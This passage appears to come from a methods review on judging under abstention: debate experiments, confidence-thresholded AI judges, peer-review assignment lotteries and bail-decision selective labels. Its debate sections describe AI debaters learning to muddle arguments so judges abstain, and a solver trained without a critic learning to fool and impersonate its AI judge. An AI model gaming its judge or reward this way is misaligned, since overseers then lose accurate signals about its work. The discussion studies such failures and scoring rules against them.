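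The table shows the results for the initial judgement. The last column leaves out abstentions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker incentive, no arguments | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| Weaker incentive, arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
| Stronger incentive, no arguments | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
| Stronger incentive, arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |

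### How the denominator changes the verdict on debate

On the questions judges answered, arguments lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points under the weaker incentive and by only 0.2 points under the stronger one. An analyst would conclude from these figures that arguments mislead judges who answer too readily but do not harm cautious ones. Parrish and colleagues similarly suggest that arguments may be more harmful when the stakes are low.

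As a share of all questions, however, the gap in correct answers did not shrink. Arguments lowered that share by 2.0 points under the weaker incentive and 2.7 points under the stronger one. Judges who saw arguments compensated by abstaining more. Their abstentions rose by 19.3 points under the stronger incentive, compared with 15.0 points for judges without arguments. Wrong answers fell by 7.1 points with arguments and 3.4 points without, but correct answers also fell slightly more with arguments.

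Which figure matters depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Under the stronger incentive, the average scores for 100 questions are

without arguments: 63.3 − 13.7L

with arguments: 60.6 − 13.3L

Judges score higher with arguments only if L is greater than 2.7/0.4, or about 6.8. At L = 3, which corresponds to a 75% confidence threshold, they score 22.2 without arguments and 20.7 with them. Under the weaker incentive, judges who saw arguments score lower for every L, because they gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones.

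All these gaps could be due to chance. With abstentions removed, none of the arguments, the incentive or the round of judging had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The reported statistics suggest that the analysis included only 13 judges. After the counter-arguments, the gap among answered questions again fell from 3.3 points to nearly zero, but the gap across all questions fell from 2.6 points to 2.0. Since the stronger incentive came later, practice may also have affected the results.

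The experiment also does not show how well judges would have done if they had to answer every question. Under the stronger incentive, the worst-case bounds on the share correct are 63.3% to 86.3% without arguments and 60.6% to 86.7% with them. The experiment gives no good evidence that arguments helped, but it cannot rule out that they helped on the questions judges skipped.

### When a debater gains from an abstention

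In this experiment, a writer who argued for a right answer earned 20 cents for each judge who chose it. A writer who argued for a wrong answer earned 75 cents for each judge who chose it or abstained. The researchers paid more for wrong answers because they are harder to defend, but this rule meant that a writer defending one could earn as much by confusing a judge into abstaining as by persuading them. The researchers did not try a different rule, so the results cannot show whether any writers tried to confuse judges for this reason.

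An AI system trained on thousands of debates would be more likely to discover such a strategy. Suppose a debater has to defend a wrong answer. If it argues clearly, it wins 20% of the time and loses 80%. If it buries the issue in technicalities, it wins 5% of the time and loses 35%, and the judge abstains in the other 60%. With 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for an abstention, the average scores are

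clear argument: 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60

muddled argument: 0.05 − 0.35 = −0.30

Reinforcement learning would favour the muddled argument, even though it wins less often. A developer who tracked only the answered questions might welcome the change, because accuracy on those would rise from 80% to 87.5%, but the judge would get only 35% of all questions right, down from 80%.

This argument assumes that the honest opponent cannot clear up the confusion. If explaining a technicality is as easy as raising it, the judge will seldom abstain and a debater will gain nothing by muddling the argument. An abstention is also better than a wrong verdict for someone who wants to use the answer. The risk comes from using abstentions in training, where they can reward the behaviour that caused them.

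### Scoring rules that discourage muddle

A developer can change what an abstention is worth to the debaters. The table shows how several rules apply to the same example. In the last two, one debater proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and the proposer loses if the judge abstains.

| If the judge abstains | Clear argument | Muddled argument |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side gains or loses | −0.60 | −0.30 |
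| A coin toss picks the winner | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Both sides lose | −0.60 | −0.90 |
| An expert decides and is right 95% of the time | −0.60 | −0.84 |
| The proposer loses, and this debater is the proposer | −0.60 | −0.90 |
| The proposer loses, and this debater is the critic | −0.60 | 0.30 |

Settling abstentions by coin toss does not help because the toss is worth zero on average. Under any rule that treats both sides alike and keeps their total score constant, an abstention must be worth halfway between a win and a loss, so a debater who expects to lose will always prefer an abstention.

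Making both sides lose removes the incentive, but it also punishes the honest debater. In the example, the honest debater's average score falls from 0.60 to −0.30 when the opponent muddles the issue. Both debaters would also lose when the evidence is unclear and the judge is right to abstain. The rule fails if training rewards each debater for the difference between the two scores, since equal penalties cancel out.

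Putting the burden of proof on the proposer discourages unclear proposals, but it also encourages critics to argue unclearly. The rule Parrish and colleagues used to pay their writers had a similar flaw, because it counted an abstention as a win for whoever defended the wrong answer.

Sending abstentions to an expert works in this example as long as the expert is right more than 75% of the time. The expert doesn't have to decide every case. If the developer sends the expert one abstention in ten at random and multiplies the resulting reward or penalty by ten, the average incentive is the same. This is inverse-propensity weighting applied to rewards, and as usual with that method, a few large values make training less stable.

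A rule that works in theory may still fail in training. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) studied a version of debate in which one system argues in steps and another estimates how likely each step is to be true. The trained systems exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training does not reliably find the behaviour the incentives are meant to produce.

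### Judges who decide when to stop

Judges can also choose how much of a debate to hear. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited debaters and judges mainly from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either ended the debate or asked for another round. The judge's score was

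log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

The researchers ranked judges by average score but paid them by the hour. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates, compared with 74% of the 96 consultancies with a human expert. This is stronger evidence for debate than Parrish and colleagues found, though these judges could not look at the story themselves and could question skilled debaters.

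Under this scoring rule, the closest a judge can come to abstaining is to give each answer 50% and stop at once, which scores −1. Judges did slightly better than that in human debates, averaging −0.89. They averaged −1.24 in human consultancies and about −1.2 in debates and consultancies with GPT-4, so in those settings they would have scored higher by stopping at once with 50% on each answer.

Some judges ended debates too soon. In a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge heard only one round. In another 8%, the judge stopped right after switching sides, so the debaters couldn't answer the judge's new reasoning. The researchers tagged errors only in debates that judges got wrong, so these figures don't measure how much stopping early raised the risk of a mistake. The researchers suggest requiring another round in both situations, which would give judges less choice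 about when to stop.

Abstaining when unsure would have removed only some of the errors, because even when judges were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time.

The scoring rule gave debaters a separate incentive to create doubt. Each debater scored log₂ of the judge's final probability for their answer. A debater whose answer has a 10% probability scores −3.32, while one at 50% scores −1 and one at 90% scores −0.15. Moving the judge from 10% to 50% therefore earns nearly three-quarters of what moving the judge from 10% to 90% would earn. If the score were the probability itself, it would earn only half. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the best strategies on some questions may produce arguments too complex for the judge, ending in stalemate. They hope an uncertain judge would at least not be misled into confidence.

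### Debate as a source of rewards

The choice of measure can affect whether debate appears to help, even when judges never abstain. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate gives more accurate training labels. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judge labelled it right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution unopposed.

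Judges in the comparison condition tended to approve whatever they saw. If 90 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who approves everything is 90% accurate but never catches a mistake. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which measures performance separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two. For each class,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of solutions given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of solutions deserving the label that receive it. The judge that approves everything has an F1 of 0.95 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

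Debate raised macro-F1 by about 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five model pairs and had no effect on the other two. Where it helped, judges approved wrong solutions less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking of its own after reading the critic's view. Elasky and colleagues tested the labels but did not train a model on them.

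In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model through debate both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and held up much better as training continued.

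The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic got the rest. The critic learned to point out real gaps, but also to quibble about ambiguous wording, for instance whether a problem concerned real or complex numbers. These quibbles rarely won a majority, but they sometimes won a few votes and so a fraction of the reward. Giving the whole reward to the majority winner would have left most of them unrewarded, but it would also have made the training signal less informative.

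The researchers also tried allowing draws. In preliminary runs, debates with draws did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes worse. Debaters may have learned to aim for draws, but the paper does not report how draws were scored or how often they occurred, so the cause could be something else. The critic could also dominate when it had no word limit. It wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long text.

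### AI judges that answer only when confident

Developers can set an AI judge's threshold for abstaining directly instead of relying on incentives. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a method for judging which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The developer picks a target, such as 90% agreement with the human majority, and the method finds a confidence threshold above which the judge should meet that target.

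To estimate confidence, the method shows the judge examples of several annotators' past choices, asks for a verdict based on each annotator's examples, and averages the probabilities. It then compares the judge's verdicts with people's on a calibration set of about 500 labelled pairs. Starting with the strictest confidence threshold, it counts disagreements among the pairs above it and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. If that limit is within the target, it lowers the threshold slightly and repeats the calculation, stopping when the limit exceeds the target.

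For example, suppose the target is 90% agreement, which means at most 10% disagreement. A threshold with 20 disagreements in 300 pairs has a disagreement rate of 6.7% and, allowing for chance, an upper limit of about 8.9%, so it passes. With 24 disagreements, the rate is 8% but the upper limit is about 10.4%, so the threshold fails. The developer can expect the chosen threshold to meet the target in at least 90% of calibration samples.

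When one model is not confident enough, the method passes the pair to a stronger and more expensive one, and it abstains only if no model is confident enough. On a dataset of summaries, with a target of 90%, the judges answered 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, they answered 63.2% of the pairs with a target of 85%, and 79.1% with a target of 80%. GPT-4 without abstention agreed with people on only about 78% of the Arena pairs.

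Newer methods try to improve this trade-off between accuracy and coverage. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining, and covers more cases than a single mode with abstention. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate when a judge chooses between two answers. In both, as in the work of Jung and colleagues, the guarantee applies only to the verdicts the judge gives.

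### What the guarantee leaves out

A developer who needs labels for the whole dataset still knows little about the cases on which judges abstained. In the summary experiment, agreement was 90% on the 55.7% of pairs that the judges answered, which amounts to agreement on half of the dataset. If the judges had to answer every pair, overall agreement could be anywhere from 50% to 94%.

Human annotators also disagreed more on the skipped pairs. In Chatbot Arena comparisons, an average of 90.2% of annotators backed the majority choice on pairs that the AI judges answered, compared with 81.5% on pairs they skipped. Abstaining on contested pairs is sensible, but a ranking based only on the answered pairs would reveal little about which chatbot handles contested questions better. Training a reward model on the answered pairs would give it mostly examples with clear winners, as happens when developers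 discard ties.

Even among answered pairs, the guarantee applies only to the average. A judge that agrees with people 95% of the time on everyday questions and 70% on legal ones would reach 90% overall if a fifth of the answered pairs involved legal questions. People can also agree on a wrong answer, particularly on the hard questions debate is meant for.

The promised rate has also been hard to reproduce. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, repeated the procedure with newer models and a target of 85%. Each group of judges passed uncertain pairs from smaller models to larger ones. The judges should have met the target in at least 90% of the 1,000 trials, and the table shows how often they did.

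| Dataset | Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS judges | Mistral, Llama and GPT-OSS judges |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 74.0% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 73.6% | 59.0% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 46.9% | 37.0% |

Jin and colleagues blame the assumption that agreement with people rises with the judge's confidence. They trained a separate model to estimate confidence, which improved every figure in the table by 2.5 to 9.3 points, but only two of the eight then exceeded 90%. Their explanation may be incomplete, because for a single judge and a fixed list of thresholds, testing the thresholds in order should limit the error even if confidence is a poor guide to agreement. Poor confidence estimates should mainly reduce coverage. The way the method combines several judges may also contribute to the problem.

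The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on some chatbots and judging others, and the method still met its targets more than 90% of the time. But nobody had trained those chatbots against the judge. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a solver trained without a critic learned to impersonate the judge and declare its own answer correct, and the judge became steadily worse at spotting mistakes. A threshold calibrated before such training might no longer hold, so the developer would have to collect new human labels as the model changed, including some for cases where the judge had abstained.

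## Peer reviewers who bid for papers

Peer reviewers at large computer science conferences look through titles and abstracts and bid on papers, with bids ranging from "eager" to "not willing". Software then combines the bids with other information to assign the papers. Some conferences now include a lottery in the assignment to make cheating harder. The lottery sends some papers to reviewers who were not the first choice, so researchers can use it to estimate how well a different assignment rule would have worked. A company that lets annotators say which items they want to label could use a lottery to make the same kind of estimate.

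*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) studies two venues. The first is a 2021 workshop on differential privacy, a mathematical approach to protecting personal data, with 95 papers and 35 reviewers. The second is AAAI 2022, a large AI conference, at the stage where each of 8,450 papers was assigned to one of 3,145 senior reviewers.

### From bids to assignments

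Bids alone would leave many papers without enough willing reviewers. At the 2016 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), 27% of reviewers made 90% of the bids, according to *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017). Each paper needed six reviewers, but 278 papers received two positive bids or fewer. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) reports that many papers still get very few positive bids. It adds that reviewers lose nothing by bidding and that conferences cannot check bids against reviewers' real interests. Bids are also a poor guide to reviewers' expertise. An early study, *Mapping the Bid Behavior of Conference Referees*, found only a weak link between bids and subject match, and 19 referees had claimed to be experts on every submission.

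Conferences therefore also use text similarity, which measures how closely a paper resembles the reviewer's own publications, and sometimes the overlap between the subject areas that authors and reviewers select. The workshop scored each pairing of a reviewer and a paper as

score = w × (text similarity) + (1 − w) × (bid)

with w at 0.5 and bids from −1 to 1. AAAI used

score = (0.75 × text similarity + 0.25 × subject match)^(1/b)

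where b is 0.05 for "not willing", 1 for no bid, 1.5 for "in a pinch", 2.5 for "willing" and 4 for "eager". Suppose the part in brackets is 0.5. An eager bid raises the score to 0.84, while "not willing" lowers it to about one in a million. An eager reviewer with a mediocre match therefore outranks someone who did not bid and has a match of 0.8.

The software then finds the set of assignments with the highest total score, subject to limits on each reviewer's workload and a ban on conflicts of interest.

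### A lottery against collusion

A reviewer who understands the formula can bid strategically to get a friend's paper and praise it, or a rival's paper and reject it. To prevent this, *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed capping the probability that any reviewer is assigned a particular paper. The algorithm chooses probabilities that maximize the expected total score within the cap, then randomly draws a complete assignment that respects them. On data from a 2018 conference, a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best possible total score. The privacy workshop set its cap at 50% and AAAI 2022 at 52%.

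Without a lottery, a conference sees only the reviews that its own rule produces. With one, some of the pairings that another rule would have made occur by chance. Saveski and colleagues estimate the average review quality under the other rule as

estimated average = (1/N) × Σ Y × (P_new / P_old)

The sum covers the reviews that took place, N is the number of reviews the conference needs, and Y is the quality of each review. P_old is the chance that the lottery would pair that reviewer with that paper, and P_new is the chance under the new rule. A pairing that had a 50% chance in the lottery and would be certain under the new rule counts twice, while one that the new rule would never make has a weight of zero.

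This is inverse-propensity weighting, but the conference's software set the response probabilities, so nobody has to estimate them as Schnabel and colleagues did for song ratings.

Suppose each of 100 papers has one keen bidder and one reviewer whose publications are very similar to the paper, and a coin toss decides which of them reviews it. To estimate the average review quality if the similar reviewer always got the paper, an analyst adds up the quality scores of the reviews those reviewers wrote, counting each score twice, and divides by 100. If they wrote 50 reviews with an average quality of 3.2, the estimate is 3.2. If the coin chose them 55 times and the average was the same, the estimate would be 55 × 2 × 3.2 / 100 = 3.52. The method is right on average over many lotteries, but the estimate from a single conference can be too high or too low by chance.

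The method also assumes that a review would be the same whatever else the reviewer had to read. That could be wrong if, for instance, people feel more confident about one paper after struggling with several others. The researchers did not test for this.

### Why some reviews are missing

The estimate requires a value for every pairing that the new rule might make, including those with no review. Saveski and colleagues treat missing values differently depending on why they are missing.

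| Why there is no review | What the analysis uses instead |
|---|---|
| The lottery could never have made the pairing | Lowest and highest possible values |
| The reviewer submitted no reviews at all | Weighted average of the completed reviews |
| The reviewer submitted some reviews but not others | Lowest and highest possible values |
| The organisers removed the pairing by hand | Lowest and highest possible values |

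Weighting cannot help with pairings that the lottery could never have made, because they violate positivity.

The researchers treat reviewers who submit no reviews as missing at random because they were probably too busy, regardless of which papers they received. Someone who reviews three papers out of four evidently had some time, and may have skipped the fourth because it was outside their field. Filling that gap with the average would make the match between reviewer and paper look better than it was, so the researchers use bounds instead.

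This distinction is sensible but may not always hold, because a reviewer who receives four badly matched papers might give up on all of them. At the workshop, where reviewers had eight or nine papers each, one absent reviewer would account for about 3% of the reviews.

A training programme gives some support to the "too busy" explanation. *The ICSE 2026 Shadow PC* (2026) reports that 102 of 183 trainee reviewers finished the programme. Before bidding began, the organisers dropped 40 of the others for not completing two practice reviews, so those 40 cannot have left because bidding brought them the wrong papers. However, trainees may leave for different reasons than senior reviewers.

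Other analyses leave missing reviews out. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020) did so when fewer than 5% of the assigned reviews from the main group of reviewers never arrived. On a scale from 0 to 5, if 5% of the values are missing, the average can vary by 0.25 points depending on what those values would have been. That is a larger difference than many changes to an assignment rule are likely to make.

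### Narrowing the worst-case bounds

Reviewers rated their own expertise on each paper, from 1 to 4 at the workshop and from 0 to 5 at AAAI, and Saveski and colleagues used these ratings as their main measure of quality. The worst-case bounds at AAAI were too wide to compare rules, so the researchers added two assumptions, one at a time.

The first assumption, monotonicity, is that if one pairing of reviewer and paper is at least as good as another on bid, text similarity and subject match, its expertise rating should be at least as high. Suppose a missing workshop review has a text similarity of 0.6 and a neutral bid. A reviewer with the same bid and a similarity of 0.5 reported an expertise of 2, and one with a higher bid and a similarity of 0.7 reported 3. The missing rating must then lie between 2 and 3, instead of between 1 and 4.

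Many pairings can't be compared because one has the better bid and the other has the better text similarity. One pairing was clearly the better match in 65.7% of the possible comparisons between observed reviews at the workshop and 28.0% at AAAI. In those comparisons, reviewers' expertise followed the assumption 79.8% of the time at the workshop and 76.4% at AAAI, and their confidence in their reviews followed it 76% and 78.9% of the time.

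Counting ties as agreement inflates these rates. Suppose 10% of reviewers choose 1, 30% choose 2, 40% choose 3 and 20% choose 4, regardless of how well the paper suits them. Two ratings would be equal 30% of the time, and the supposedly better match would have the higher rating in half of the remaining cases, so the assumption would hold 65% of the time by chance. Where the observed ratings violate the assumption, the method adjusts them as little as needed to satisfy it, then calculates the bounds.

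The second assumption, called Lipschitz smoothness, is that similar pairings give similar results:

|Yᵢ − Yⱼ| ≤ L × (distance between pairings i and j)

The distance is the average difference in bid, text similarity and subject match, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When L is 30, two AAAI pairings that differ by 0.1 in only one of these features can differ by at most 1 point of expertise (30 × 0.1/3). As L grows, the assumption has less effect, and the result approaches the ordinary worst-case bounds.

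The researchers set L so that fewer than 10%, 5% or 1% of comparisons between observed reviews violated it. At AAAI, this gave values of 30, 40 and 100. The typical missing pairing there was 0.0011 away from an observed one, so even with L at 100, expertise could differ between the two pairings by at most 0.11 points.

That is a strict requirement for a single rating, since two people with almost identical matches can easily choose different whole numbers. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) applies smoothness to the average result for pairings with given features, which is easier to believe. Both assumptions also require unobserved pairings to behave like observed ones, even though the lottery mostly produced good matches.

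The researchers checked that the method could tell good assignments from bad ones by comparing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring assignments among pairings the lottery could have made. The table gives the 95% intervals for average expertise in both.

| | Highest-scoring assignment | Lowest-scoring assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop, worst-case bounds | 2.61 to 2.70 | 2.55 to 2.61 |
| Workshop, monotonicity | 2.66 to 2.68 | 2.55 to 2.60 |
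| Workshop, smoothness | 2.65 to 2.67 | 2.55 to 2.59 |
| AAAI, worst-case bounds | 3.39 to 3.52 | 3.26 to 3.38 |
| AAAI, monotonicity | 3.476 to 3.478 | 3.339 to 3.342 |
| AAAI, smoothness | 3.476 to 3.481 | 3.340 to 3.344 |

The assumptions make the AAAI intervals much narrower, but the intervals appear to allow too little for chance. Each pairing had at most a 52% chance, so the researchers saw only about half of the reviews that either assignment would have produced. If ratings typically vary by about a point, the missing reviews alone should make an interval about 0.04 points wide, but the narrowest are about 0.003. The published formula may explain this, because it divides the variance of the estimated average by the number of reviews, which that variance already takes into account. If the researchers used the formula as printed, their allowance for chance was about 17 times too small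 for the workshop and about 92 times too small for AAAI.

### Text similarity, bids and the cost of chance

At the workshop, raising the weight on text similarity from 0.5 to between 0.75 and 0.9 increased estimated expertise. The improvement was statistically significant even with the ordinary worst-case bounds, though it may be less certain if the researchers' intervals are too narrow. Weights below 0.75 produced nearly the same assignments as the original rule. Above 0.9, so many of the new pairings were impossible under the original rule that the researchers could not tell from the data whether the assignments were better.

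At AAAI, the researchers found no similar reason to trust bids less. Giving positive bids more influence seemed to raise expertise slightly, if it had any effect. Some of that gain may have come from removing the lottery, because the researchers compared the actual assignment, which used a lottery, with alternatives that didn't. They also varied the balance between text similarity and subject match. Relying mainly on subject match lowered expertise, but Saveski and colleagues, in a summary for the Peer Review Congress, report similar quality for text weights of 0.5 and 0.75.

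The lottery had little effect on reviewer expertise. At the workshop, removing it would have left expertise almost unchanged, although the lottery noticeably reduced the total matching score. At AAAI, expertise would have been slightly higher with a cap of 60% or more. Judging the lottery only by the matching score would therefore have overstated its harm to expertise, at least at the workshop.

### Expertise is not accuracy

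A reviewer can know a field well and still misjudge a paper. Nobody in this study checked whether the reviews were correct, and most papers have no agreed answer to check them against. The measure may also favour text similarity. The workshop asked reviewers how well each paper matched their expertise, and text similarity measures how well the paper matches their publications, so the two measures should agree even if close matches do not produce better judgements.

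Other studies show that the two can be only loosely related. Novice reviewers in the 2020 experiment reported less expertise but wrote longer reviews. According to *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022), reviewers at AAAI 2021 who felt more confident gave fewer borderline scores. This makes their reviews more decisive but not necessarily more accurate. Some of the 27 senior reviewers interviewed for *Hands-Off or Hands-On* (2026) complained of colleagues who judged papers confidently without clear justification.

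Expertise can also affect how generous reviewers are. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) studied scientists ranking one another's proposals for telescope time. Reviewers who reported some knowledge of a proposal's topic tended to rank it better than average, while self-described experts did not. Assigning more experts could therefore lower a proposal's ranking, but this would not show which group was right.

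Asking authors to rate the reviews would introduce a different bias. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), authors rated reviews that recommended accepting their papers about 1.4 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than reviews that recommended rejection. The preference remained when the researchers compared matched pairs of reviews.

Seeking better-matched reviews might also reduce reviewers' goodwill. Saveski and colleagues point out that people may be more willing to review again if they receive papers they bid on.

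### Bidding since 2024

NeurIPS first used a lottery to assign papers to reviewers in 2024. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) report that it kept 98% of the best possible matching score. Reviewers who bid usually received papers they wanted, while those who did not bid got papers based on text similarity alone.

The next year, the conference reduced the influence of bids because some reviewers were bidding dishonestly. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the organisers say that relying more on automated matching probably added other kinds of noise to the reviews. They considered the change worthwhile anyway, but did not measure its effect on review quality.

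For its 2026 conference, AAAI made collusion harder while still letting bids influence assignments. It used a lottery to match 22,495 papers with a pool of 24,854 reviewers, and made it less likely that two people who had bid on each other's papers would be assigned to review each other's work. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, report that the first round had no such pairs, compared with 950 under the standard method, and kept 97.2% of the best matching score. More than half of the 16,010 reviewers with at least one positive bid received only papers they had bid on, so the reviews still came largely from people interested in the topic.

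### People who never join the pool

All of these methods start with people who have agreed to review. Refusals seem to be uncommon at conferences but frequent at journals. In *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a survey with 120 respondents, the typical researcher had declined one or two conference invitations in the past year, and journal invitations more often. *Ten simple rules for suggesting reviewers during a paper submission* reports a 33% success rate for invitations from *PLOS Computational Biology*. *Opening the black box*, written by journal editors, reports that they increasingly have to invite more than 20 people to get two reviewers, and that most of those invited never reply.

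How editors invite people affects who accepts. *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* reports a trial of a new reviewing system in which 8.6% of invitations to people with no connection to the project succeeded. When members of the project's advisory board wrote to people in their own networks, the rate among new reviewers rose to 53%. That solved the shortage of reviewers, but more of the reviews then came from the board's acquaintances. A lottery among people who accept cannot correct for this, because those who declined have no chance of being assigned a paper.

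### Designing a lottery to learn from

A cap on the probability of any pairing is a good defence against collusion but only a modest help to researchers. It doesn't guarantee positivity, which requires a minimum chance for every pairing that another rule might make. For example, a 50% cap can be satisfied with only two possible reviewers for each place, even if thousands are available.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023) describes a lottery that spreads the chances more widely, and recommends it as a better basis for analyses like Saveski and colleagues'. It replaces each probability x in the total score with a function f(x) that rises more slowly as x grows, so raising the probability of an already likely pairing adds less to the total. Suppose two reviewers with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 compete for one place. With a 90% cap, the earlier lottery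 gives them chances of 90% and 10%. If f(x) is x − x²/2, the new one gives them about 53% and 47%.

NeurIPS used this method in 2024, and the number of possible pairings rose from 62,916 to 191,266. Many other pairings are still impossible. To save computing time, the AAAI 2026 algorithm considers only the most promising reviewers for each paper, as Cui and colleagues explain in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (2026). A single pairing with a very small chance of being chosen can also dominate the estimate, as the rarely rated song did.

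Organisers can avoid both problems if they decide in advance which rules they want to compare. They could set a minimum probability of 20% for every pairing that any of those rules would make, so that no weight exceeds five. A labelling company could do the same by letting annotators bid on topics, assigning items by lottery and recording the probabilities. Annotators could still skip items they received, and the company would need worst-case bounds or a random audit for those items. But it would know how likely each annotator was to receive each item, which it cannot know when annotators pick their own.

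## Bail judges whose decisions determine which outcomes are seen

Many American courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, much like the lottery a labelling company could use. At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial, based largely on whether the judge thinks the defendant would return to court. The court finds out whether that prediction was right only if the judge releases the defendant.

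Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. It also affects banks, which never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid a loan. In bail cases, let Y be 1 if a defendant would miss court after release and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if the judge releases them. Y comes from the court's attendance records.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on such records estimates only how often people miss court when a judge has decided to release them. This is narrower than what its users think it estimates.

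### Why released defendants are a poor guide to detained ones

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. Half have a relative in the courtroom who promises to bring them back, and 10% of this half would miss court, compared with 40% of the other half. The judge can see the relatives, but the database doesn't record them. The judge releases 450 of the safer half and 150 of the riskier half.

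Of the 600 people released, 105 (17.5%) miss court. Of the 400 detained, 145 (36%) would have missed it if released. A model trained on the released defendants predicts 17.5% for everyone with this record, which is about half the actual risk for those detained.

Weighting cannot correct this, because everyone released has the same record and so gets the same weight. The outcomes are missing not at random, as are the judgements of overseers who avoided bad answers as well as difficult ones.

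Weighting can fail even when the records contain everything that matters. Some defendants have no chance of release, which violates positivity. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes a similar problem in hospitals, where doctors may test only patients who have certain symptoms. If a few patients without those symptoms are tested, they can dominate a weighted estimate, as the rarely rated song did.

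Hospital datasets often count untested patients as healthy, much as a naive developer counts uncopied chatbot answers as bad. But hospitals record who was tested, whereas chatbot logs don't show who was inclined to copy. Chang and Wiens use the testing records to train a model on tested patients, estimate the probability of illness for untested ones, and retrain the model on both groups, adjusting for how likely each patient was to be tested. The method assumes that the recorded features are enough to predict illness, so it would not help with the relatives in the courtroom.

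### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which compares an algorithm with a judge without guessing what detained defendants would have done. It requires judges who differ in how many people they release. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to a lenient judge, who releases 900, and another 1,000 to a strict judge, who releases 600. Of those 600, 60 miss court, or 10%.

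The algorithm, trained on other cases, ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by predicted risk. The analyst then pretends to detain the 300 with the highest predictions, which leaves 600, the same number that the strict judge released. The lenient judge released all 600, so the court knows whether each of them appeared. If 42 missed court, the failure rate is 7%, compared with the strict judge's 10%.

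Random assignment makes this comparison fair because the two judges had similar defendants to choose from. Without it, the lenient judge might have released more people only because the caseload was easier. The method still works if judges use information that isn't in the records. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

However, the lenient judge and the algorithm produced the 7% together. The judge had already detained 100 people, perhaps for good reasons that were not in the algorithm's data. Suppose the algorithm, working alone on all 1,000 defendants, would release 560 of the people the judge released and 40 of those the judge detained. If 38 of the 560 missed court, and the outcomes for the other 40 are unknown, the algorithm's failure rate could be anywhere from 6.3% (38 of 600) to 13% (78 of 600). The strict judge's 10% falls within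 that range, so we could not tell from the records whether the algorithm was better on its own.

Contraction also cannot test a release rate above the most lenient judge's 90%, because it can only remove people from the released group. When the comparison depends on one judge's cases, the difference could also be due to chance. With 600 people on each side, the gap of three percentage points has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

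### What an algorithm might have changed in New York

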